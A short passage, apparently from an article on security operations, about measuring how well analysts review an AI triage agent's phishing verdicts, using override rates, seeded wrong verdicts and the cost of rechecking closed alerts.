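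Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the software with how often it is wrong. Reviewers who never overrule software that is known to make mistakes are not really reviewing it. But a high override rate can be misleading. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who could see the agent's verdicts overruled about 16% of its "not malicious" verdicts, although only 5% were wrong. Only about one in six of these overrides was justified, and the analysts still missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly dismissed. A SOC should also measure the share of the software's mistakes that people correct, which it can do by deliberately inserting wrong verdicts for them to review.

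Rechecking 10% of closed alerts would cost the example firm about $18,000 a year. The firm would rarely find a missed attack this way, but it would regularly see how well analysts justify their decisions.

The firm should decide in advance which results would lead it to change something. In its cost estimate, it assumed that analysts recognise 80% of attacks. If they caught 33 or fewer of 50 seeded attacks, the whole margin of error would lie below 80%, and the firm would have good reason to revise the estimate.
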